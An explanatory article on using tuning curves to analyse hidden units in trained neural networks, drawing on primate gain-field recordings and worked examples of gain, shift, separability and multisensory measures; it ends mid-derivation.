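# Tuning-curve analysis of hidden units in trained neural networks

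## Tuning curves, gain fields and the problem of locating things

Tuning-curve analysis shows what a single neuron, or a single unit in an artificial neural network, responds to. The experimenter varies one property of the input, holds everything else constant, and plots the response against that property. Neurophysiologists use the method on living neurons, but it works just as well on the hidden units of an artificial network, which lie between its input and its output.

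A hidden unit does very little. It multiplies each incoming signal by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function. Andersen and Zipser (1988), in *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations*, used an S-shaped function, the sigmoid, so that the output of unit $j$ is

$$o_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_i w_{ji} s_i + \theta_j\right)}}$$

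where the $s_i$ are the incoming signals, the $w_{ji}$ the weights and $\theta_j$ the bias. The output stays near 0 for low totals, climbs, and levels off near 1. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's final output is close to the desired one. Nobody decides in advance what any particular hidden unit will respond to, so one has to test it afterwards.

Suppose a network's input is a row of light sensors covering directions from 40° left to 40° right, and an experimenter moves a spot of light along the row. One hidden unit gives almost no output until the spot reaches the centre, responds most when the spot is 10° to the right, and drops to nothing beyond 20°. The plot of output against spot position is the unit's tuning curve. Its preferred input is 10° right, where the curve peaks. Its receptive field is the range from about 0° to 20° right, where the light changes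 the unit's output.

Experimenters can also measure tuning curves for properties other than position. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) applies the method to "digital twins", networks trained to predict the activity of neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex. The hidden units showed structured tuning to the orientation, contrast, phase and spatial frequency (how fine the pattern is) of the test patterns. The distributions of tuning differed between network designs, even though all had the same training objective.

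### Where a thing is, relative to what

The method had its classic use in a problem with two inputs. The eye moves in the head, so the place where an image falls on the retina gives a target's position relative to the direction of gaze and nothing more. To turn the head towards the target, or reach for it, an animal needs the position relative to the head or the body. Andersen, in *Encoding of Intention and Spatial Location in the Posterior Parietal Cortex* (1995), illustrates this with a person who reaches for a cup, once while looking at it and once while reading a newspaper. The cup is in the same place both times, but its image falls on the centre of the retina in one case and far out on the periphery in the other. With the head still, the relation is a sum:

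head-centred position = retinal position + eye position

Andersen (1988), in *Visual and Visual-Motor Functions of the Posterior Parietal Cortex*, gives an example in which the eyes point 10° to the right of straight ahead and the image of a target lies 10° to the right of the line of gaze. The target is then 20° to the right of the head. If the eyes return to straight ahead, a target whose image falls on the same patch of retina is only 10° to the right of the head.

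A reference frame is the body part or object that a position is measured from. In Chang (2013), *Coordinate transformation approach to social interactions*, a neuron has an eye-centred frame when its receptive field is anchored to a location on the retina. Adding eye position to retinal position gives a head-centred frame. Adding the head's position on the body as well gives a body-centred frame, and signals from the balance organs of the inner ear can relate this frame to the outside world.

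People evidently carry out some such conversion, since they can reach accurately for a target without watching their hand, wherever their eyes point. Further evidence is that the world appears to jump when someone presses on an eyeball, but not during a voluntary eye movement, although the image slides across the retina in much the same way. Patients with damage to the posterior parietal cortex, towards the back and top of the brain, can see objects but fail to reach for them accurately or steer round them, so this region was the obvious place to look for neurons with head-centred receptive fields.

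Each time the eyes moved, a head-centred neuron's receptive field would have to shift across the retina by the same angle in the opposite direction to stay over the same place relative to the head. An eye-centred neuron would keep its field on one patch of retina. Physiologists therefore expected to find one of these two patterns, but the recordings matched neither exactly.

### Recordings from area 7a

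Andersen and Mountcastle (1983), in *The Influence of the Angle of Gaze upon the Excitability*, recorded from single neurons in area 7a of the macaque posterior parietal cortex. Each monkey sat with its head fixed, 34 cm from a large screen. To get a drink, it closed a key when a small light came on, kept its eyes on the light, and released the key when the light dimmed. The experimenters controlled where the eyes pointed by placing the light at one of nine positions. While the monkey held its gaze, they flashed a 6° square at a constant distance and direction from the light, for example 10° above it. The square therefore landed on the same patch of retina every time, and only the angle of the eyes in the head differed.

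In 44 of the 72 neurons (61%), the response changed significantly with the angle of gaze. The true share is probably higher, because many of the other 28 were tested with the gaze only 10° off centre. Between two gaze angles 20° apart, the median ratio of the stronger response to the weaker was 3.8, a drop of about 73% (the paper's abstract gives 78%). The experimenters generally picked the steepest 20° of each neuron's range, so this figure is closer to a maximum than to an average. In about half the neurons, the response rose smoothly as the gaze moved in one direction, and in the rest it was highest or lowest with the eyes straight ahead.

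A neuron whose response to a stimulus at one retinal spot changes with gaze could still be head-centred, because a head-centred field would slide off the test spot as the eyes moved. Andersen and Mountcastle therefore looked for the edges of the receptive fields at different gaze angles. They found edges in 25 of the 44 neurons, and in all 25 the edge moved across the screen with the eyes. In 19 of the 25, the field was so large that they could find only the inner edge, which makes the evidence a little weaker. In a few neurons, the field also widened symmetrically when the gaze strengthened the response. Scaling should produce roughly this effect, because a taller curve rises above the background further out on both sides while its centre stays in place.

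The effect depended on what the monkey was doing. When it was alert and looking around without a task, gaze angle affected the responses of only 5 of 48 neurons. Of 18 neurons tested in both conditions, nine showed the effect during the task and none showed it without the task. Andersen and Mountcastle concluded that sensory feedback from the eye socket was an unlikely cause, since the eyes moved through a wide range of angles in both conditions. They favoured a signal from the brain's own system for directing gaze.

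Andersen, Essick and Siegel followed this in 1985 with recordings that Andersen and Zipser describe at length. They mapped a neuron's receptive field while the monkey looked straight ahead and found the retinal spot that gave the strongest response. Then they flashed a stimulus at that spot while the monkey looked at each of nine points. The map of these nine responses is the neuron's gain field. One neuron fired strongly when the monkey looked 20° up and 20° left, less when it looked straight ahead, and not at all when it looked 20° down and 20° right.

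They obtained complete maps for 87 neurons and asked how well a flat, tilted plane would describe each:

$$\text{response} \approx a + b\,e_x + c\,e_y$$

Here $e_x$ and $e_y$ are the horizontal and vertical eye position. Sixteen neurons had no gain field in the response to the flash. Of the remaining neurons' gain fields, 39% were adequately described by a plane. Another 38% had a planar tilt plus a significant departure from it, usually a bump, and 23% had no planar part and usually had a peak. Andersen and Zipser judged about half of the fields with both a tilt and a departure to be nearly planar, and so put the planar or largely planar share at 55%. The share rises to 78% when the measure is the neuron's total firing, including background. They argue that total firing is the better measure because it is what the neuron passes on to other neurons. Planar gain fields are therefore common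 in area 7a, but their estimated share depends a good deal on the measure used and on which fields are counted as planar.

The monkey's view of the room also changes with gaze, so the experimenters used two controls to test whether that view was producing the effect. They made many of the recordings in complete darkness except for the fixation point and the flash. In a lighted room, they also used prisms to change the angle of the monkey's eyes without moving the background image on the retina. Eleven of 12 neurons gave the same result with the prisms as without.

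The experimenters also measured responses along a whole line through the receptive field at two or more eye positions. In the four neurons whose curves Andersen and Zipser reproduce, the curve grows and shrinks with gaze but keeps its peak and its symmetry. They describe the firing rate $A$ as a product,

$$A = G(e_x, e_y) \times W(r_x, r_y)$$

in which $W$ is the receptive-field profile over retinal position $(r_x, r_y)$ and $G$ is a gain that depends only on eye position. This is gain modulation: the second signal multiplies the tuning curve and leaves the preferred input where it was.

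A neuron of this sort carries limited information about head-centred position. Andersen's 1988 chapter gives the example of a cell whose receptive field is 10° to the right of fixation and which responds only when the monkey looks 10° to the right. The cell can fire only for a target 20° to the right of the head, but it stays silent for a target there if the eyes point elsewhere. Andersen reports that nobody had found a cell that signalled head-centred position regardless of eye position. The position can be recovered from many neurons together, and a network that Zipser and Andersen trained to add retinal position and eye position developed similar hidden units.

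Andersen, Bracewell and colleagues (1990), in *Eye position effects on visual, memory, and saccade-related activity*, later recorded from area 7a and the neighbouring lateral intraparietal area, where many neurons are active before eye movements. In most cells, eye position changed the strength of the response to light, the activity while the monkey remembered a target, and the activity tied to the eye movement, but not the cell's preferred direction. Andersen and Buneo (2002) describe at least two parietal regions where the gain of retinal response fields also depends on head and limb position.

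### Two meanings of "shift"

Saying that a neuron's response "shifts" with gaze can mean either that the response changes in size or that the preferred input changes. The table compares two imaginary units whose tuning curves are identical when the eyes point straight ahead. Responses are in arbitrary units.

| Direction of gaze | Gain-modulated unit: preferred retinal position | Gain-modulated unit: peak response | Head-centred unit: preferred retinal position | Head-centred unit: peak response |
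|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° left | 10° right | 10 | 20° right | 20 |
| Straight ahead | 10° right | 20 | 10° right | 20 |
| 10° right | 10° right | 30 | 0° | 20 |

A full tuning curve clearly distinguishes a head-centred unit from one with a gain field, but with a single test spot the two can look much the same. Suppose the head-centred unit has a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 10°, and the experimenter always presents the spot at 0° on the retina. As the gaze moves from left to right, the response rises from about 3 to 12 to 20. This looks very much like a sloping gain field, although the unit's gain never changes and its curve only shifts across the test spot. To tell whether the curve is scaling or shifting, one has to measure the response at several retinal positions for every direction of gaze.

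The choice of axis causes a second confusion. Chang simulates an eye-centred neuron with a gain field, and the caption describes tuning curves that "scale and shift" with eye position. Multiplying a curve by a constant cannot move its peak along the retinal axis, but if one plots the same responses against head-centred position, the peak moves by exactly the change in gaze. It is clearer to use "shift" only for a change in the preferred input and to name the axis on which it occurs. *Motor-Related Signals in the Intraparietal Cortex Encode Locations* makes a similar distinction, defining a neuron's reference frame by where its response fields line up across gaze angles, regardless of response size. In some neurons, the fields do not line up exactly in either frame.

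*The coherent organization of mental life depends on mechanisms for context-sensitive gain-control* defends the usual definition of gain modulation, a change in response amplitude that leaves a neuron's selectivity unchanged, but acknowledges that some researchers have trouble separating changes in gain from changes in selectivity. The distinction can be hard to apply to real neurons. In *Subunit-specific behavioral modulation of sensory tuning in the visual cortex*, an animal's running speed changes the gain of visual neurons by different amounts for different stimuli. If a neuron's tuning curve has peaks at two opposite directions of motion, and running strengthens one more than the other, the neuron's preferred direction could flip by 180° even though neither peak has moved.

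### Why test a trained network

Measuring whole curves in an animal is slow. Andersen and Mountcastle usually made one electrode penetration a day, in a session of six or seven hours, for two to four weeks in each hemisphere. They identified 564 light-sensitive neurons in 11 monkeys and could analyse the effect of gaze in 102 of them. Many receptive fields extended beyond the 100° test area. They called for complete maps of the fields at different gaze angles, with and without attention, but acknowledged that this would be a formidable job.

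For a network, a short program can produce the corresponding map. Nine eye positions and a grid of 100 retinal positions make 900 inputs, and a computer can record every hidden unit's response to all of them. Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of artificial networks, lists this first among the advantages over neuroscience in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, and notes that researchers often record how every unit in a network responds to millions of natural stimuli. Experimenters can also read every weight to see which inputs drive a unit and how strongly. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026) adds that such networks are "fully malleable", so researchers can alter them at will and run experiments that would be impossible in a living animal.

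Hidden units are easy to record, but their tuning curves may not explain anything. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) defends the study of single neurons on the condition that biological constraints both limit which algorithms a brain can use and shape the tuning of its neurons, so that tuning can reveal the algorithm. An artificial network has such constraints only if someone builds them in, so this defence does not automatically apply to it. The method needs checking in brains too. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that neuroscientists have little empirical evidence that their standard analyses find what they are looking for, and proposes testing them on artificial networks, where an experimenter can form a hypothesis from the tuning curves and then compare it with the weights.

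## Measuring gain, shift and combined tuning in a unit

To test a hidden unit for gain modulation, an experimenter varies two signals together, such as the position of a light on the retina, $x$, and the position of the eye in the head, $e$. One formula covers most of what $e$ can do to the tuning curve over $x$:

$$R(x,e) \approx g(e)\, f\big(x - s(e)\big) + b(e)$$

Here $R$ is the unit's response and $f$ is its tuning curve with the eyes straight ahead. The gain $g$ scales the curve vertically, the shift $s$ slides it along the retina, and the offset $b$ adds the same amount to the response at every retinal position. With the eyes straight ahead, $g = 1$ and $s = b = 0$. In a pure gain field, only $g$ changes with eye position. The formula leaves out changes in the curve's width or shape, which also happen.

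### Recording the response matrix

The procedure for a trained network has six steps:

1. Freeze the weights, so that testing cannot change the unit.
2. Choose the two signals to vary and a fixed value for every other input.
3. Choose the values of each signal and present every combination. Five retinal positions and three eye positions make 15 inputs.
4. Record the unit's output for each input in a matrix $R(x,e)$, with one row per eye position and one column per retinal position. Record the total input to the nonlinear function too.
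5. Plot each row as a tuning curve, with all the curves on the same axes.
6. Measure how the curves differ in gain, offset and preferred input.

In an animal, the third step takes the longest because a neuron fires a different number of spikes each time the same stimulus is shown. Danz, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2020), in *The Effects of Depth Cues and Vestibular Translation Signals on the Rotation*, recorded from MSTd, an area of macaque cortex that responds to large patterns of visual motion. They combined eight directions of self-motion with several kinds of eye rotation. One version of the experiment had 114 conditions, usually repeated five times each, for a total of 570 trials per neuron. A network without internal noise always gives the same output for the same input, so one pass is enough. Repeating each condition is still necessary if the stimuli differ in ways that the grid does not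 control, as photographs of the same object do.

Some units barely respond to anything on the grid, and the peak of an almost flat curve isn't a meaningful preferred input, so the experimenter needs to set a minimum response before measuring one. *Learning Multisensory Integration and Coordinate Transformation via Density Estimation* tested a network that had learned to combine the sight of a hand with the felt angles of the arm's joints. It counted a hidden unit as tuned if its probability of firing varied by more than 0.1 over the stimulus range. Along one arc of hand positions, 137 of the 900 hidden units met this criterion.

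### Three imaginary units

Suppose three units have the same tuning curve when the eyes point straight ahead:

$$f(x) = 20 \times 2^{-(x/20)^2}$$

The response is 20 at the centre of the retina and 10 at 20° to either side. The gain-modulated unit's peak stays in place, and its gains are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. When the eyes move 20°, the head-centred unit's peak moves 20° across the retina in the opposite direction, and the intermediate unit's peak moves 8°. Negative angles are to the left.

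| Unit | Eye position | −40° on retina | −20° | 0° | 20° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-modulated | −20° | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.6 |
| | 0° | 1.3 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1.3 |
| | 20° | 1.9 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 1.9 |
| Head-centred | −20° | 0.0 | 1.3 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| | 0° | 1.3 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1.3 |
| | 20° | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Intermediate | −20° | 0.4 | 5.1 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 3.4 |
| | 0° | 1.3 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1.3 |
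| | 20° | 3.4 | 15.6 | 17.9 | 5.1 | 0.4 |

### Shift and the displacement index

The displacement index divides the shift by the change in posture:

$$D = -\,\frac{x^*(e_2) - x^*(e_1)}{e_2 - e_1}$$

where $x^*(e)$ is the preferred retinal position at eye position $e$. The minus sign is there because a head-centred unit's preferred position moves across the retina against the eyes. When the eyes move from straight ahead to 20° right, $D$ is 0 for the gain-modulated unit, 1 for the head-centred unit and 8/20 = 0.4 for the intermediate one.

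Published indices often reverse this scale. *Distributions of Visual Receptive Fields from Retinotopic to Craniotopic Coordinates* measured each field's position on the screen and divided its displacement by the change in eye position. With the head still, an eye-centred field moves across the screen with the eyes and scores 1, while a head-centred field stays still and scores 0. *Distinct spatial coordinate of visual and vestibular heading signals in macaque FEFsem* also gives an eye-centred neuron an index of 1. On both scales, the intermediate unit would score 0.6 instead of 0.4.

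The result also depends on how one locates the peak. In the intermediate unit's rows, the largest recorded response is at 0° for all three eye positions, because the grid has no points between 0° and 20°. Taking that response as the peak would give $D = 0$ and make the unit look eye-centred. *Distributions of Visual Receptive Fields* instead uses the field's centre of mass, which is the average position weighted by response. For the intermediate unit with the eyes 20° left, the centre of mass gives 7.8° and an index of 0.39, which is nearly right. For the head-centred unit it gives 18.7° and an index of 0.94, which is slightly too low because the edge of the grid cuts off part of the field.

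Another method compares the whole curves. *Distinct spatial coordinate* fills in each curve to steps of 1°, slides one curve along the other, and takes the displacement $k$ at which their covariance is greatest:

$$k^* = \arg\max_k \ \mathrm{cov}\big[R_i(\theta),\, R_j(\theta + k)\big]$$

The neurons in that experiment were tuned to heading, the direction of self-motion, so $\theta$ is heading here. The index is $k^*$ divided by the difference between the two eye positions. Because heading is circular, doubling the height of one curve doubles the covariance at every displacement and leaves $k^*$ unchanged, so a change in gain does not look like a shift.

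A single value of $k$ describes the shift of a tuning curve only if the whole curve moves together, which it may not. When an animal moves forward, the visual scene expands from a point ahead of it, and when it moves backward, the scene contracts towards a point. An eye rotation displaces these two points in opposite directions. If a neuron simply follows the image, the forward and backward halves of its tuning curve will therefore move in opposite directions. For this reason, Sunkara, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2015), in *Role of visual and non-visual cues in constructing a rotation-invariant representation*, measured the two halves separately in VIP, another macaque area with neurons tuned to heading.

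Danz and colleagues used the same method in MSTd. They first rescaled each curve recorded during eye rotation to match the minimum and maximum of the curve without rotation. They then slid the reference curve in 1° steps and kept the displacement with the smallest squared error for each half of the curve. To estimate the uncertainty, they randomly resampled the trials 1,000 times and remeasured the shift each time. They discarded a shift if its 95% confidence interval was wider than 45°, if the curves were not significantly tuned, or if the response in that half was too weak. These rules removed 34% of the measurements.

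When a tuning curve has two peaks, the best match can line up the wrong pair of peaks and miss the true shift by as much as 180°. So if a two-peaked neuron gave a shift above 90°, Danz and colleagues looked for a smaller displacement that also fitted well. Hidden units need the same check. In the hand-position network, many units had several peaks over the full two-dimensional workspace, although the sampled units had at most one along the arc.

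### Gain, offset and separability

A simple test for gain is to plot a unit's responses at one posture against its responses at another, with one point per stimulus, and fit a straight line. *Untangling stability and gain modulation in cortical circuits with multiple interneuron classes* uses this measure on a simulated circuit. A slope above 1 indicates that the responses are multiplied, a slope below 1 indicates that they are divided, and a nonzero intercept indicates that an amount is added or subtracted. For the gain-modulated unit in the table, going from straight ahead to 20° right gives a slope of 1.5 and an intercept of 0.

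The head-centred unit's tuning curve only shifts, but the fitted line has a slope of 0.31 and an intercept of 5.7, which would suggest division plus an upward offset. The line explains just 9% of the variance, a sign that this reading is wrong. It is safer to measure the shift and align the curves before fitting the line.

Separability tests the whole matrix in one go. A pure gain field has the form $R(x,e) = g(e)\,f(x)$, so every row of the matrix is a multiple of the same curve, and in linear algebra such a matrix has rank one. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one layers:

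$$R(x,e) = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k(e)\, v_k(x), \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

The singular values $\sigma_k$ give the sizes of the layers. A convenient index is the share of the first:

$$S = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

The gain-modulated unit has singular values of 45.9, 0 and 0, so $S$ is 100%. The intermediate unit has 41.0, 10.9 and 1.6, and $S$ is 93%. The head-centred unit has 35.8, 21.2 and 8.5, and $S$ is 71%. A unit can therefore have a substantial shift and still have $S$ above 90%.

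Background activity inflates the index $S$. Adding 50 to the head-centred unit's response to every stimulus would raise $S$ from 71% to 99%, because a large constant is a rank-one layer. One should therefore subtract the response to no stimulus before the decomposition.

For noisy data, the first singular value also needs a significance test. *Reference frames for reaching when decoupling eye and target position in depth* made 3 × 3 matrices of a neuron's mean activity over eye and target conditions. It classed a neuron as separable if the first singular value was significantly larger than the one obtained after randomising the conditions. Such a test has to shuffle individual entries, because reordering whole rows or columns doesn't change the singular values. A neuron can pass and still have a sizeable second singular value, so "separable" here is a weaker condition than "rank one".

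One has to check that $u_1(e)$ varies before calling a unit gain-modulated, because $S$ can be high even when the second signal has no effect. A unit whose response does not depend on eye position has identical rows, so its matrix also has rank one. *Simulating the Cortical 3D Visuomotor Transformation of Reach Depth* varied hand, target and fixation distance in a trained network while holding every other input constant. The two hidden units it presents as typical each responded to either hand distance or target distance, but not both.

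A low $S$ can also be mistaken for evidence of a shift when it comes from an additive offset. A unit that just adds, $R(x,e) = v(x) + p(e)$, has a fixed preferred input, but its response matrix has rank two and so is not separable. *Learning Multisensory Integration* treats separability as the sign of a gain field without a shift, but one needs the plotted curves to distinguish an offset from a shift.

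To find the reference frame of an inseparable unit, researchers use the gradient of the response, the direction on the grid in which it changes fastest. If a unit's only change is a shift, its response is $f(x + De)$, where $D$ is the displacement index. Differentiating gives

$$\left(\frac{\partial R}{\partial x},\ \frac{\partial R}{\partial e}\right) = f'(x + De)\,(1,\ D)$$

so the gradient lies at an angle of $\arctan D$ to the retinal axis. That is 0° for an eye-centred unit, about 22° for the intermediate unit and 45° for a head-centred one. The gradient points in opposite directions on the two sides of a peak, so a plain sum over the grid would cancel out. Doubling every angle before adding the arrows, and halving the angle of the total, avoids this.

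With three signals, the experimenter needs to analyze all three pairs. *The human primary somatosensory cortex encodes imagined movement in the absence of sensory information* arranged each neuron's firing rates by the positions of the hand, gaze and target, and calculated a summed gradient for every pair. Only the pattern across all three results could identify the reference frame.

*Learning Multisensory Integration and Coordinate Transformation via Density Estimation* applied a gradient analysis to its hand-position model and found units with $D$ at 0, at 1 and in between. In some units $D$ was above 1, so the field moved further across the retina than the eyes had turned. The same kind of model can also produce other mixtures of these units, so the proportions in one trained network are not very informative by themselves.

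### Tuning in two senses

When the two signals come from different senses, the experimenter needs the unit's tuning curve for each sense alone and its response to both together. Danz and colleagues measured these for heading by moving the monkey on a platform with a blank screen, then showing the visual motion with the platform still, and then combining the two. In a network, the experimenter can test one sense alone by setting the other sense's inputs to the value they have when there is no stimulus.

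Congruency compares the two single-sense curves. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the preferred directions in senses $A$ and $B$, their difference around the circle is

$$\Delta = \min\big(|\theta_A - \theta_B|,\ 360^\circ - |\theta_A - \theta_B|\big)$$

A congruent unit has $\Delta$ near 0° and an opposite unit has it near 180°. For a non-circular property such as distance, one can use the correlation between the two curves, $C = \mathrm{corr}(R_A, R_B)$, which is near 1 for congruent units and near −1 for opposite ones. Suppose a unit's responses to the sight of a near, middle and far object are 2, 6 and 10. Responses of 1, 3 and 5 to their sound would make it congruent ($C = 1$), and 5, 3 and 1 would make it opposite ($C = -1$). The correlation does not depend on response size, so a unit can have $C = 1$ even if one sense hardly drives it.

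Additivity compares the response to both senses with the sum of the separate responses. As *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* recounts, Meredith and Stein used this comparison in 1986 on neurons in the cat's superior colliculus, a midbrain structure. With sound ($A$) and vision ($V$), the measure is

$$\text{difference from additive (\%)} = 100 \times \frac{R_{AV} - (R_A + R_V)}{R_A + R_V}$$

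If a neuron fires 4 spikes per second for sound alone and 6 for light alone, the sum is 10. A response of 15 to both together is 50% above the sum, or supra-additive, and a response of 8 is 20% below it, or sub-additive. Very few of the cat neurons matched the sum exactly.

A departure from the sum shows that the senses interact somewhere before the output, but not how they interact. An ordinary sigmoid unit can respond above or below the sum. Suppose a unit adds its inputs and has a bias of −4. If each sense contributes 2, either one alone gives an output of 0.12 and the two together give 0.50, which is 110% above the sum. If each contributes 6, either one alone gives 0.88 and the two together give almost 1, which is 43% below the sum. The weights are the same in both cases, and only the strength of the stimuli changes. Additivity measured at one stimulus strength is therefore a poor way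 to classify hidden units.

### When a sum looks like a product

Standard hidden units add their inputs and pass the sum through a nonlinear function, which gives many of them convincing gain fields even though they do not multiply their inputs together. Brozović, Abbott and Andersen (2008), in *Mechanism of gain modulation at single neuron and network levels*, distinguish this route to gain modulation from one in which a neuron multiplies its two inputs directly.

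With an exponential nonlinearity, the two routes give exactly the same responses. If $v(x)$ is the visual input and $p(e)$ the posture input, then

$$e^{\,v(x) + p(e)} = e^{\,v(x)} \times e^{\,p(e)}$$

If a unit adds its visual and postural inputs and passes the sum through an exponential, its output is a visual tuning curve multiplied by a gain that depends only on posture. The matrix of outputs across visual inputs and postures then has rank one, and no test on the output alone could show that the unit adds its inputs. A sigmoid is close to an exponential when its total input is well below zero, so a weakly driven sigmoid unit behaves almost the same way.

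Networks often use units with a threshold instead, which output zero up to the threshold and the excess above it. Suppose the threshold is 4 and three stimuli provide visual inputs of 10, 6 and 2, so the outputs are 6, 2 and 0. If a change of posture adds 3 to each input, the inputs become 13, 9 and 5, and the outputs become 9, 5 and 1. The first two outputs grow by factors of 1.5 and 2.5, and the third rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is not constant. The offset is not constant either, since the increases are 3, 3 and 1.

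The usual indices would nevertheless report gain. The first singular value accounts for 99% of this small matrix. A line fitted to the two sets of responses has a slope of 1.29 and an intercept of 1.6, which suggests a multiplication with a small addition. With noisy data, few experimenters would doubt it. A stricter check uses any two stimuli and two postures. For a true product, multiplying the diagonal entries of the 2 × 2 block gives the same result either way:

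$$R(x_1,e_1)\,R(x_2,e_2) = R(x_1,e_2)\,R(x_2,e_1)$$

The first two stimuli give 6 × 5 = 30 on one side and 2 × 9 = 18 on the other, so the responses are not a product.

Genuine multiplication can fail the same check. *NMDA-driven dendritic modulation enables multitask representation learning in hierarchical sensory processing pathways* describes a unit whose modulating signal can change either a gain $g$ on the input or a bias $b$:

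$$y = \sigma\big(g\,\mathbf{w}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{x} + b\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is here the nonlinear function, $\mathbf{x}$ the inputs and $\mathbf{w}$ their weights. With the threshold of 4 as before, a gain of 1.5 turns the visual inputs into 15, 9 and 3 and the outputs into 11, 5 and 0. Compared with 6, 2 and 0, the ratios are 1.8 and 2.5. The signal multiplies the input by exactly 1.5, but no constant ratio appears in the output, because the threshold does not grow with the input.

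The apparent effect of posture also depends on the horizontal axis. If the threshold unit's output is plotted against its total visual input, a posture input of 3 shifts the whole line 3 units to the left without changing its slope, so the effect is additive. If the same responses are plotted against stimulus position, they form a taller curve. *Multiplicative Gain Changes Are Induced by Excitation or Inhibition Alone* (Murphy and Miller, 2003) makes this distinction for cortical neurons. Earlier theory had concluded that extra excitation or inhibition alone could not multiply the curve of firing rate against input current, but experiments in living animals measure firing rate against a property of the stimulus. A *Correction* (2005) reports that a bug in the simulations set one excitatory conductance to 0.65 nS·ms instead of the stated 7.2, and that the stated value makes the firing rates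 much too high. The simulated figures therefore used about a tenth of the stated value.

Brozović and colleagues derive a mathematical constraint that can distinguish a direct product from a sum followed by a nonlinearity, given enough data of the right kind. They apply it to a coordinate-transformation network with sigmoid units, which learns the additive form, and compare this network with one whose units can approximately multiply.

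The fourth step of the procedure also records the unit's total input, which can be observed directly in an artificial network. If retinal position and eye position reach a unit through separate connections, its total input is always $v(x) + p(e)$ plus the bias. Eye position then adds the same amount for every stimulus, and because a sigmoid only rises, the stimulus with the largest total input also produces the largest response. Such a sigmoid unit can show gain but cannot move its peak, so an apparent shift must be a measurement error.

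Shifts can arise in later layers without any unit multiplying or any weight changing. Suppose a unit adds the outputs of two units with the bell-shaped curve used above, one peaking at 0° and the other at 20°. With equal gains, the sum peaks at 10°. If a change of posture halves the second unit's gain, the peak moves to about 5°. Duong, Bredenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Coding Efficiency in Recurrent Cortical Circuits via Gain Control*, work out the case of units that feed one another. Their responses settle at

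$$\mathbf{r} = (\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{W})^{-1}\,(\mathbf{g} \circ \mathbf{f})$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ holds the units' input-driven responses, $\mathbf{g}$ their gains and $\mathbf{W}$ the connections between them, and $\circ$ multiplies the two lists item by item. Without connections, a gain change only rescales a unit's own curve. With them, it can alter the tuning of the other units. What networks can compute with such gains is a matter for theory.

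### Other ways to misread the grid

A unit's separability score depends on the axis against which its responses are plotted. On a retinal axis, the head-centred unit in the table scores 71%. Replotting its responses against head-centred position, $x + e$, makes all three curves coincide and raises the score to 100%. The gain-modulated unit's response matrix has rank one on the retinal axis but not on the head-centred axis, where its peak moves. A high score in one frame therefore means little without the score in the other.

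If the peak lies outside the tested range, shift and gain can be impossible to tell apart. For example, if the grid covers only the rising side of a curve and the response there grows as $e^{x/10}$, moving the curve 5° to the left multiplies every recorded response by 1.65, exactly as a gain of 1.65 would. If the response rises in a straight line, a shift looks like an offset. Sunkara and colleagues criticise earlier work on heading for testing only headings within 32° of straight ahead. In that range, neurons that prefer sideways motion have curves that only rise or fall, so sliding one curve along another gives no clear best match. They also criticise studies that used three headings and compared only the order of the responses, since a curve can shift without changing that order.

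Saturation hides gain when a unit is near its maximum output. For a sigmoid unit, adding a posture input of 1 multiplies the output by 2.6 when the total input before posture is added is −4, by 1.5 when it is 0, and by only 1.03 when it is 3. An experimenter who uses only strong stimuli might conclude that posture has no effect. Testing at several stimulus strengths reveals the problem. The simulated neurons in *Computing the effects of excitatory-inhibitory balance on neuronal input-output properties* have a similar limit. In one condition, inhibition had a mainly multiplicative effect on the response, but only below saturation.

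Measures designed for neurons, whose firing rates cannot fall below zero, can go wrong for the many artificial units that give negative outputs. If posture changes a unit's gain from 1 to −1, its peak becomes a trough and the highest response jumps to another stimulus, although the matrix still has rank one and the curve has not moved sideways. The percentage measure of additivity can also fail. If sound gives +2 and light gives −2, their sum is zero and the percentage is undefined. For such units, it is better to report slopes and intercepts and to track the peak and trough separately.

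Averaging over a third variable can erase the effect the experimenter is looking for. Averaging the head-centred unit's three rows in the table gives 3.8, 10.4, 13.3, 10.4 and 3.8, a broad curve centred on the retina that shows no sign of a head-centred frame. Averaging over time can have the same effect. In Sunkara and colleagues' experiment, the monkeys' eyes swept across the screen, but their average position was the centre in every condition, so the average response could not distinguish an eye-centred frame from a head-centred one. The change in response during the sweep could distinguish them, and it was about two-thirds of what a fully eye-centred frame predicts.

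Finally, a grid can contain inputs that were absent from training. In the example, a light at 40° on the retina with the eyes at 20° is 60° from straight ahead relative to the head. If training covered only targets within 40° of straight ahead, the response in that corner of the matrix is an extrapolation and may distort an otherwise regular curve. The digital twins in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* learned from five-frame clips of naturalistic video, while the tuning tests used static gratings that filled the field of view. In the same study, decoding the direction of moving random dots from the frozen networks stayed close to chance for most designs. The networks may lack motion information, or the dots may differ too much from the training videos to reveal it. Marking which combinations occurred in training, and repeating the measurement on those alone, helps to separate the two explanations.

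## What theory says about gain fields and single units

Head-centred position is the sum of retinal position and eye position, but neurons in area 7a appear to multiply the two signals. This is because a neuron receives each position as the responses of many other neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves, not as a number, and it often has to produce another bell-shaped curve that peaks at a particular place relative to the head. If $x$ is retinal position and $e$ is eye position, the required response is $f(x+e)$, where $f$ is bell-shaped, and no sum of retinal responses and eye-position responses can equal it.

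To see why, take any response that is a function of $x$ plus a function of $e$. For any two retinal positions and any two eye positions,

$$R(x_1,e_1)+R(x_2,e_2)=R(x_1,e_2)+R(x_2,e_1)$$

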